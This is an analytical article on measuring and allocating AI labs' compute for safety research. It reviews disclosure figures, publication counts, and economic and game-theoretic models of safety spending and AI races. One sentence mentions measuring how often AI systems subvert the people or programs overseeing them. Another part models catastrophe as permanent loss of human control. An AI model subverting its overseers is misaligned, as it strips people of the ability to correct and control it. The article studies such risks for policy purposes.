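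Anthropic's registration statement for a public share offering should provide better figures for the middle column. Anthropic had filed it by late October, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In these filings, companies must report the cost of providing their service separately from research and development, which gives a firmer basis for estimating how much compute serves customers. The rules don't require a separate figure for safety research.

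The choice of denominator also affects how progress looks. In Larsen and Dean's second example, the lab has moved most of its capability compute elsewhere. Non-capability research rises from 4 to 11 percent of all compute, a little under threefold, and from 6 to 37 percent of research compute, about sixfold. Both pairs of figures are accurate, but a lab that wanted to look good would quote the second.

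### What other labs disclose

Denain and Wu wrote in March 2026 that companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute. Their figures for OpenAI are estimates made from outside the company. Park writes that until Anthropic's report, outsiders had no way to check how much of a frontier lab's resources went to safety research. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to one safety team, but that figure is what the company intended to give and doesn't measure what the team received.

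Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to companies that earn most of their money from advertising, so company accounts are even less help there. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks AI companies to publish the amount of compute they used to train each model, a much simpler figure than a safety share. They already know it and could publish it at once. Until they publish more, there is little basis for ranking the labs by how much compute they give to safety.

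### Counting people when AI does the work

Headcounts should capture some of the safety work that compute figures miss, but they are becoming a less reliable measure. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Still, if AI multiplies what a researcher can do, the number of researchers matters less than how much AI each of them can use. A lab could double its safety staff and still devote a smaller share of its research to safety if it gave nearly all its AI agents to the capability teams.

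Researchers have proposed several measures of how far AI is taking over AI research. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of salaries. As that share rises, counting people captures less of the work and counting compute captures more. Other measures are how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert the people or programs overseeing them.

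Anthropic has built its own measure and found that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's involvement on a six-step scale from none to full autonomy. In August, AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but had full autonomy in none of it.

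A copy of Claude was therefore grading how much Claude does. Park notes that outside checking would require a method shared by several labs, and a third party or another company's model to test the judge. The index also combines safety and capability work. If Anthropic published separate figures for each, outsiders could see whether AI was speeding up safety research as much as the capability research it has to keep pace with.

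### Counting publications

Publications offer a much longer record. The three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, or general capability. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, excluding that year's NeurIPS.

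The 2019 figure represents only nine papers, so the 25-fold rise starts from a very small base. The more recent growth is better supported, with 101 safety papers in 2023 and 999 in 2026. Interpretability and alignment training account for nearly half of the safety papers, and these are the fields where people argue most about whether the work also advances capability. Only nine papers in the whole period were about control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to.

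These numbers mostly describe people outside the labs. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. So the rise to 8.3 percent is good evidence that academic interest has grown, but weak evidence about how any company divides its resources.

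*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the item was about safety. The author rounded that probability to count the item as safety or not, then fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic.

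The result for Anthropic surprised the author, who offered the innocent explanation that its product teams had started to publish more. The three records also differ in kind. A paper in an index is a smaller event than a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic does. Each item counts once, whether it reports a year's work or a week's.

A more general objection is that labs publish little of their capability work, because rivals could copy it, so safety's share of their publications is larger than its share of their work. Let s be safety's true share of a lab's projects, and suppose the lab is k times as likely to publish a safety project as a capability project. Safety's share of its publications is then ks / (ks + 1 − s). If s is 6 percent, that share is 24 percent when k is 5 and 39 percent when k is 10.

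Nobody has measured k. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers, so the motive for secrecy is real. In some places the bias may be smaller or even reversed. The January count's author knows safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seem to find it harder than their peers elsewhere to get permission to publish. Labs also have a commercial reason to announce new products, even when they keep the methods secret.

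Secrecy can also distort trends. If a lab publishes less of its capability work each year, safety's share of its publications rises even when the work hasn't changed. Some of OpenAI's apparent improvement could be due to this. Growing secrecy about capability can't explain the fall in safety's share at Anthropic, because it would have pushed that share up. Either safety became a smaller part of Anthropic's research, or the company began to publish much more about its products.

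## Working out how much safety research to buy, and who gives it up

If a lab gives 6 percent of its research compute to safety, that figure alone doesn't show whether it gives too little. Economists would say that a decision-maker should keep moving dollars or chips into safety research as long as the next one does more good there than in its current use, and stop when the two are equal. This rule is easiest to apply to a single decision-maker with no rivals, because the only loss from delay is then that the benefits arrive later.

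Arguments about AI risk are usually about the size of the danger, but under the rule, someone who wants to double a safety budget also has to show that more research would reduce it. A safety team that has prevented a disaster may still deserve no more money if it has already tried every promising idea, while a mediocre team may deserve a lot more if nobody has done the easy work yet.

Each addition normally achieves less than the one before. A team uses its first hundred chips for the experiment it most wants to run and the next hundred for its second choice. Without these diminishing returns, the rule would give all-or-nothing answers, because if the first chip were worth buying, every other chip would be too.

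Some safety research takes time whatever the budget, so doubling the budget for the last month of a project achieves much less than doubling it from the start. Slowing capability research is therefore another way to increase safety, because it gives slow safety research more time to finish. Pursuing safety uses compute and may cause delay, and the economic models differ mainly in which of these two effects they include.

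### Why richer societies buy more safety

Two papers on economic growth explain why the right amount of safety spending changes as a society gets richer. In *Life and Growth* (2016), the Stanford economist Charles Jones divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner divides scientists between raising consumption and building up safety technology. Gan notes that both models shift resources towards safety as society grows richer, provided the value of extra consumption falls fast enough.

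Suppose the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, a common assumption. If a person's income and consumption both double, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to her, while staying alive is worth at least as much as before. She would therefore pay at least four times as much to avoid a given risk of death, which is at least twice as large a share of her income.

Jones concluded that a rich society may do best to slow or even stop some dangerous technologies. Aschenbrenner's work suggests that we may live in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risks but too poor to spend enough on reducing them. It may then be best to grow faster to get through the dangerous period sooner. That advice is harder to apply to AI, because the technology that would make people rich enough to pay for safety is also the source of the danger.

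### A share of national income

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, puts a number on the spending. He takes it for granted that someone will build advanced AI. A typical person then chooses how much of her income to consume and how much to spend on lowering a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a decade. She cares only about her own life. At the best level of spending,

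s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. The first term on the right, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The risk itself is δ, and v is the value of the rest of her life, measured in years of consumption.

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, and average consumption in 2023 was $56,000 a person, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 180. Jones combines this with a risk of 1 percent and a very weak effect of spending, 0.01. Multiplying the three gives 0.018, or 1.8 percent of GDP.

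For a fuller answer he needs to know how the risk responds to larger sums, and he assumes a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here x is spending, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. In his baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ is a half. He sets α so that spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. Spending 10 percent of GDP every year for ten years would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Spending 20 percent a year would cut it to 0.625 percent, and 30 percent a year to about 0.56 percent.

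For small amounts of spending, the best share is roughly

s ≈ W − 1/(ξT)

where W is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's income. ξ is the fraction of that risk that a year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years available. After allowing for discounting and for the ten years that will have passed, the rest of a life is worth about 120 years of consumption. Half of a 1 percent risk to it is worth 0.6. Subtracting 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2, leaves 40 percent of GDP. That is too much for a small-spending approximation, and the exact solution is 15.8 percent.

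| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% |
| Five years to act | 16.9% |
| Twenty years to act | 10.2% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% |

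The best share of resources to spend on safety research is low when spending achieves little, because people should keep more of their money. The share rises as spending becomes more effective, then falls because the useful work is finished sooner.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best share to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs and at least 1 percent in nearly two thirds. Spending nothing is best when ξ × T × W is below 1. The baseline value is 3, so the best budget falls to zero if safety spending is a fifth as effective as Jones assumes, or if the risk is a fifth of the assumed 1 percent. People can disagree about the budget for either reason, because estimates of the risk differ by at least that much and nobody has measured ξ.

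For comparison, Jones points to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a death rate of about 0.3 percent. He concedes that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the best amount. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general. They prefer this argument to one based on the vast number of people who might live in the future. That argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so they think democratic governments can't use it.

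Even 1 percent of American GDP is about $850 a person each year. Anthropic's estimated safety compute, at 6 percent of its 2025 research compute, would cost less than a dollar per American. The gap is so wide that Jones's case for spending more holds even if his inputs are quite uncertain, but it is much less useful for deciding how fast to spend. In his model, twice the money in half the time has the same effect on the risk, which can't be true of research that has to wait for results. The model also leaves out customers and capability research, so it can't help a lab decide which of them should give up chips.

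### One third, or one quarter

Most proposals for how much labs should devote to safety are round fractions. Gan recounts that in 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a wider category than safety research. If the target is applied only to compute, a lab that uses 55 percent of its compute for research of all kinds would meet it by using about 18 percent of its total compute for safety.

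ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ties the share to a level of capability. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6 Astra scores 169 on it, and the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, puts AI that beats top experts across the board at about 210. Labs would have to give safety a quarter of their compute by 205, and more after that.

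The quarter is based on nuclear power plants, which often put 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs into safety, at the low end. ptd takes the midpoint. The level of 205 comes from comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage at $700 billion for Chernobyl and $3 billion to $6 billion for a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the worst AI attack so far. The strongest public model at the time scored 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, an AI attack as costly as Chernobyl becomes possible at a score between about 203 and 208.

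ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate. The nuclear figure has a different weakness. A containment building and spare cooling pumps are safeguards that engineers know how to build, and their share of the cost is what remains after someone has priced each one. Most of the money for AI safety would go to finding out what to build. A closer comparison to the nuclear figure would be what a lab spends on monitors, security and slower but safer designs.

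Neither proposal estimates what the last unit of safety research would achieve, so neither can show that its share is better than half or double that amount. ptd doesn't really claim to show this, and describes 25 percent as obviously not enough, but defends it as something labs might accept and as a precedent for stronger measures. That is a reasonable case for having some number, since one that people can remember and check may do more good than a better one that nobody adopts.

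Setting a safety share also doesn't determine how a lab divides the rest of its compute. One of Lifland and colleagues' options for slowing American labs uses the same 25 percent as a minimum for safety research that outsiders can see, but it reserves at least 70 percent for customers, which leaves at most 5 percent for everything else. Under ptd's proposal, a lab could take the whole quarter from its customers and develop stronger models as fast as before. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, sets no safety share and doesn't address who should give up compute for one.

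### One lab's compute

Gan studies this second decision. The model has one lab and a regulator who wants to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator must also limit how much service customers lose and ensure that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late.

The model covers a transition that starts with AI that can automate coding and ends with AI that beats top experts. At full speed, the lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and finishes in 18 months. The hazard, the probability per month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't yet, is

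λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the lab's best model and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. The first term, h(F), is the danger of using a model that capable for a month. The second term is the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability rises rather than how long the rise takes. A lab that takes twice as long to make the same improvement therefore faces the same danger from training but twice as many months of danger from use.

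S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales down both kinds of danger. It grows by

Ṡ = σ × [½ + ½√(s/5%)]

each month, where s is safety's share of compute and σ is 0.086. The first half inside the brackets is what a lab learns without dedicated compute, for instance by studying the models its customers use. The other half needs compute and has diminishing returns. Raising safety from 5 to 10 percent therefore adds only about a fifth to the rate of learning. At 5 percent, the lab needs about eight months to learn enough to halve the hazard, and at 10 percent it needs a little under seven.

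The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole transition. Gan sets this probability at 75 percent at full speed, which makes H about 1.39. A plan that halves H lowers the probability to 50 percent.

Capability research has diminishing returns as well. Its speed rises with the square root of the compute it gets, so a lab that halves the share of compute going to capability research still does that research at 71 percent of its former speed. The lab's total compute doubles every six months, so its research speed doubles every twelve. By month 18, the full-speed lab has done 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83, units of research. The slowed lab has done the same amount when 2^(t/12) − 1 reaches 1.83 × √2, or 2.59, at month 22.1. Halving capability research's share of compute therefore delays the end of the transition by 4.1 months. If the lab's compute didn't grow,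 the delay would be 7.5 months.

If all the compute this frees went to safety, safety's share would rise from 5 to 30 percent. The lab would learn about 72 percent faster and have 23 percent longer to learn.

### Customers or capability research

Moving chips from customers to safety research does not delay AI development, but customers get less service for 18 months. Gan allows them to lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the transition, or about two months' worth. If the lab keeps its compute shares constant throughout, it can raise the share for safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent by cutting the customers' share from 45 to 35.2 percent. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent.

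From that point, the lab could take the next percentage point from capability research instead. The transition would end about three days later, and safety researchers would have slightly more time before each new level of capability arrived. Under Gan's baseline, a point taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers.

Customers can also lose more, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research no longer needs once the transition is over. How much the delay in compute matters depends on what customers could do with the extra chips. Gan compares a case in which customers can use all of them, so that their share of compute jumps to 95 percent, with one in which their share stays at 45 percent because the chips or data centres don't suit their needs.

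| Customers' share after the transition | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, if customers pay | If capability research pays |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The chips for safety research can come from customers or from capability research, and the two sources are equally good when customers could use 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the transition. Above that threshold, the chips should come from customers, because delaying the transition would keep them waiting for something valuable. Below it, some should come from capability research as well.

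The threshold rises with the amount of service the regulator is willing to sacrifice. Customers lose little when their share falls from 45 to 44 percent, but much more when it falls from 10 to 9. Once the regulator accepts losing more than about 30 percent of service, taking the next chip from capability research reduces service less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use 95 percent of the compute afterwards. So a regulator may be able to get a modest increase in safety research without slowing AI, but probably not a large one.

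### Spending early

The timing of the extra safety research matters more than a small cut in capability research. If safety research gets a constant share of compute, the permitted loss of service reduces the probability of catastrophe to 57.7 percent. With the same loss, the best plan Gan found that takes all the extra compute from customers reduces it to 51 percent. That plan starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and lowers the share in steps, back to 5 percent by the time the AI is halfway to the final level of capability. Letting the lab cut capability research too improved the best result by less than one percentage point, even where customers couldn't use the freed chips.

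Safety knowledge gained early is worth more because it protects against all the danger still to come, and three quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the climb. Customers also lose less early on, when the lab has less compute and weaker models to offer them.

This is the opposite of ptd's proposal, a share that rises with capability. It also conflicts with Jones's 2016 paper and Aschenbrenner's, in which a society spends more on safety as it gets richer. Gan traces the difference to three assumptions: a unit of service counts the same at every date, the danger ends with the transition, and safety research depends on its share of compute rather than the amount. If the amount of compute mattered as well, waiting would look better, since the same share buys twice as many chips six months later.

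Researchers might also learn more from later models, as Amodei believes they have since 2023. Gan's baseline assumes that safety work is equally productive throughout the transition. Gan finds that safety work would have to become more than three times as productive over that period for a rising safety share to be better, and even that might not be enough. A threefold rise is possible if Amodei's comparison with studying bacteria applies to the next 18 months as well as the last few years. Otherwise, waiting until AI almost matches top experts before requiring a quarter of compute for safety would miss most of the months in which the research does the most good.

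### Where the numbers come from

The 75 percent and the belief that sets how productive safety research is are both judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, the probability falls to 40 percent under a stricter regime, which Gan interprets as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing. The division of compute, the split between the two kinds of danger and the tenfold gain in research speed are assumptions. The results show what follows from these beliefs, and Gan calls them a conditional scenario.

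If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the best plan that takes chips from customers lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases the plan removes a little under half of the total hazard. The choice between taking chips from customers and taking them from capability research stays the same, because it depends on ratios of hazard. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore still agree on who should give up the chips.

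They would also have to agree about how productive safety research is. If a 12-month pause would have lowered the probability of catastrophe only from 75 percent to 50, the best customer-funded plan leaves it at 58 percent. In the extreme case where nobody learns anything, moving chips from capability research to safety research makes a catastrophe more likely, because the lab spends longer with dangerous models. Gan's argument for slowing down therefore depends on people learning something in the extra time.

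Other assumptions can reverse the choice of who gives up chips. A high threshold favours taking them from capability research, while a low one favours taking them from customers.

| Change to Gan's baseline | Threshold | Who should give up compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on what customers can use |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
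| Research speed responds weakly to compute (a power of 0.3 instead of 0.5) | 98.2% | Capability research |
| Research speed rises in proportion to compute | 41.1% | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Extra service loses its value faster (a power of 0.25 instead of 0.5) | 239.9% | Capability research |
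| Extra service loses its value more slowly (a power of 0.75) | 42.9% | Customers |

A threshold above 100 percent means that taking compute from capability research loses less value than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use. Some evidence on the last two rows comes from economists who studied short-run demand for AI output. They found that when the price falls, the amount people buy rises only slightly more than proportionally. Gan infers that extra service loses its value very quickly, which favours cutting capability research, though customers may find more uses for cheap AI over a longer period.

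Committing early to fixed shares is harmful when safety research has spillover, meaning that it also advances capability. Such research brings forward the models that customers are waiting for, so the regulator could have given it a larger share. Gan compared 13 descriptions of safety research. When customers can use all the freed chips, the worst mistake adds almost 6 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Finding out whether there is spillover would eliminate that increase, while finding out whether safety research is weak would leave it unchanged.

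The assumption that the danger ends with the transition hardly affects who should give up resources for safety research, but it greatly affects the level of risk. When Gan lets the danger continue afterwards, fixed shares within the same budget leave the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent. The fall from 75 to 51 percent therefore assumes that AI that beats top experts is safe once people have reached it under control, perhaps because it helps to align its successors. Many people who worry about AI would reject that assumption before any of the others.

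The row about capability research's starting share may settle the question for a real lab. Gan finds that once this share passes 64 percent, the chips for safety research should come from capability research, no matter how much compute customers could use. Larsen and Dean's example lab, with 64 percent in capability research and 19 percent for customers, is almost exactly at that threshold. Anthropic's registration statement implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. This is firmer evidence than the press projections of revenue and margins, which had suggested that research took at most 58 percent.

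Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. The company reports that demand has historically exceeded its available compute, so customers already get less than they want. But the other 73 percent or more also includes free users, safety work and the company's own use of its models. If those take more than about 9 percentage points, capability research could be below 64 percent, and the choice of where to take the compute from would again depend on how much customers could use at the end.

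## Allowing for what rivals will do

A lab with rivals can lose its lead by slowing down, so its best division of compute depends on what it expects them to do, and theirs depends on what they expect it to do. Economists look for a Nash equilibrium in such situations. This is a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own, but it can still be bad for everyone involved.

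### Two teams and one winner

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

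A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Winning like that is worth about s − d to the follower, since that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower holds back as long as

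s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ d/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, or complete safety if d/e is more than 1.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can set its safety as high as 0.25 and still expect to win, which leaves a 75 percent chance of disaster. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to 0.05, which would give it a 5 percent chance of success. It has no reason to do so, because it values the leader's success at a fifth of its own, and a fifth of the leader's 25 percent chance is also 5 percent. With a lead of 0.6, the leader can set its safety as high as 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25 percent.

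The formula gives some support to people who want a careful lab to be well ahead, but the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead relative to enmity, so halving enmity makes it as safe as doubling its lead would. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and they point out that people can do more about enmity than about how much a technology rewards risk-taking.

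More teams usually make the race more dangerous. If the teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 0.8, the average gap between the best two is 0.27 with two teams and 0.13 with five. At an enmity of 0.8, these gaps give a 67 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 percent with five.

The modellers were surprised to find that the risk of a disaster can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's capability. With two teams and the same numbers, the chance of a disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 70 percent if each team knows only its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut its precautions, and so does a team that can see a rival close behind.

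The model is very simple. The teams choose only once, so they can't watch each other and respond. Their capability is set by luck, so they can't increase it by using chips that would otherwise go to safety research. A disaster is always worth zero to everyone, so the model can't show whether a worse one would make the teams more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to companies and suggests that their enmity might be low because coming first may not be worth much more than coming second, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy they depend on.

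### Whether danger slows a race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that companies won't slow down, however bad the possible disaster, if everyone suffers it equally. The model, which first circulated in December 2025, starts from the economics of irreversible investment. A company that is unsure whether an expensive project will work can often gain by waiting, because it may find out before spending the money. Waiting is worth less if a rival may take the whole market in the meantime.

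Tan applies this to two players deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and the first player to deploy it gains V, while the other gets nothing. Otherwise both players lose D. The two payoffs are

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from the disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

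Suppose deployment costs 10 and has an 80 percent chance of being safe. A player would rather lead than follow once the prize is worth 12.5. But if each player loses 100 in a disaster, deploying has a positive expected payoff only when the prize exceeds 37.5. Between those values, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", both players want to deploy first even though they expect to lose by doing so. If each player loses 1,000 in a disaster, the upper end of the range rises to 262.5 and the lower end stays at 12.5.

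If a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the size of the disaster matters again, but perversely, a larger disaster gives the player more reason to go first. This extra incentive equals D multiplied by the difference in safety. In the example with a disaster of 100, a lab that believes its system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent likely gains an extra 10 from going first. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the lab would want to go first even if the prize were worthless. Labs make this argument when they justify staying ahead by saying they are more careful than whoever would replace them, and the more dangerous they think AI is, the more reason it gives them to hurry.

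Sharing the prize can remove the problem. In the same example, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives 40 percent of the value of a safe system. Tan also considers making the leader legally liable for a disaster, which would work because the follower wouldn't have to pay.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, its rival will deploy at once with the same chance of disaster. If the rival waited too, both would have longer to make the system safe, and a larger D would be a good reason to take that time. In Tan's equations, safety can improve with time, but the comparison between leading and following holds the date fixed.

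In 2025 Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied the decision before a race begins, when each side can still choose whether to join. They treat it as a game between two equal players and don't assume that either racing or restraint is right. According to Tan's summary, they find that restraint is stable if the expected harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of getting there first, because each side then prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. If the advantage is greater than the harm, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. Tan replies that the race has already started, so each side should expect its rival to accelerate and can no longer deter it.

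*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms may race at an expected loss, but only when there are enough of them. Each firm in the model divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Adding firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed, even if the total stays the same, and makes a catastrophe more likely if someone does build AGI. Each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI until the number of firms passes a critical point, after which achieving it has a negative expected value and the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a firm may as well take part and hope to win, because a catastrophe would affect it either way.

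### When two firms can hold each other back

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia have studied when firms might slow down without an agreement, purely because each can see what the other is doing.

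*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to full speed and change it at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, g, a fraction of full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, there is a risk of a catastrophe that would end both firms' profits, and this risk may grow as the gap widens.

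A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Two firms that slow down together from full speed to the speed of safety therefore give up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival is still advancing. These two amounts decide what happens:

| Hazard from racing | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
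|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race at full speed, but not pace together permanently |
| Between the two amounts | Either race or pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pace, but not race at full speed regardless of the state of safety |

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, high enough that both firms are better off if they pace together. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing is about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. So two sensible firms could both pace or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.

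Faster progress on safety lowers both amounts, because firms that keep pace with it have less growth to give up. If safety in this example advanced at 90 percent of full speed, the amounts would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. So besides making systems safer, safety research makes it easier for rivals to slow down together, a benefit that a single-lab model misses. But when the hazard rises steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium however close the speed of safety gets to full speed. And if safety is already far behind, the leader races on, because it would have to give up too much to wait for safety to catch up.

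Pacing also becomes harder if firms can hide their progress. If each firm sees its rival's models only six months after they are developed, and safety advances at half of full speed, a firm could race for those six months and gain a lead of three months' full-speed progress before its rival noticed. In the middle range of hazards, pacing can fail if the delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay. At high enough hazards, pacing works however long the delay, because a firm would rather keep to the safe speed whatever its rival does.

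*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) changes two of these assumptions. In its model, the danger comes only from developing more capable technology, not from using what already exists, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm is also unsure whether its rival is the kind that would never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust they might stop at once or race to disaster, and at high levels it becomes very unlikely that two rational firms race forever. Better monitoring can make things worse. A firm that will learn quickly when its rival stops may wait for its rival to stop first, which can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately.

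Firms can't spend anything on safety research in either model. Safety advances on its own in the first and doesn't advance at all in the second. Both model how fast to develop AI, and they bear on how to divide compute only through the share that goes to capability research.

### How much of the racing comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion to Gan's model of one lab's compute, gives rough estimates of the effect of competition. It keeps the same 18-month transition and 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, but now three labs each choose their own share of compute for capability research. Safety research stays at 5 percent, and customers get the rest.

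Each of the three labs has two reasons to go faster than they would choose to go together. One is that a catastrophe caused by any lab hurts all of them, but each lab's research adds only its own part of the total hazard. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The other is that a lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning it, against 33 percent if all three are level.

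To compare these reasons, Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard for a lab to accept it. Under a rule that binds all three labs, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough, since delay only postpones the profits. Labs that choose separately require 0.75 percent if they have no prize to compete for, and 8.3 percent if they do.

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of the transition | Probability of catastrophe |
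|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Prize for speed, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Best common rule for the labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the prize first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the best common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, removing the prize accounts for only 39 percent. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters so much because the two reasons multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it adds will take three times as much risk for the same chance at the prize.

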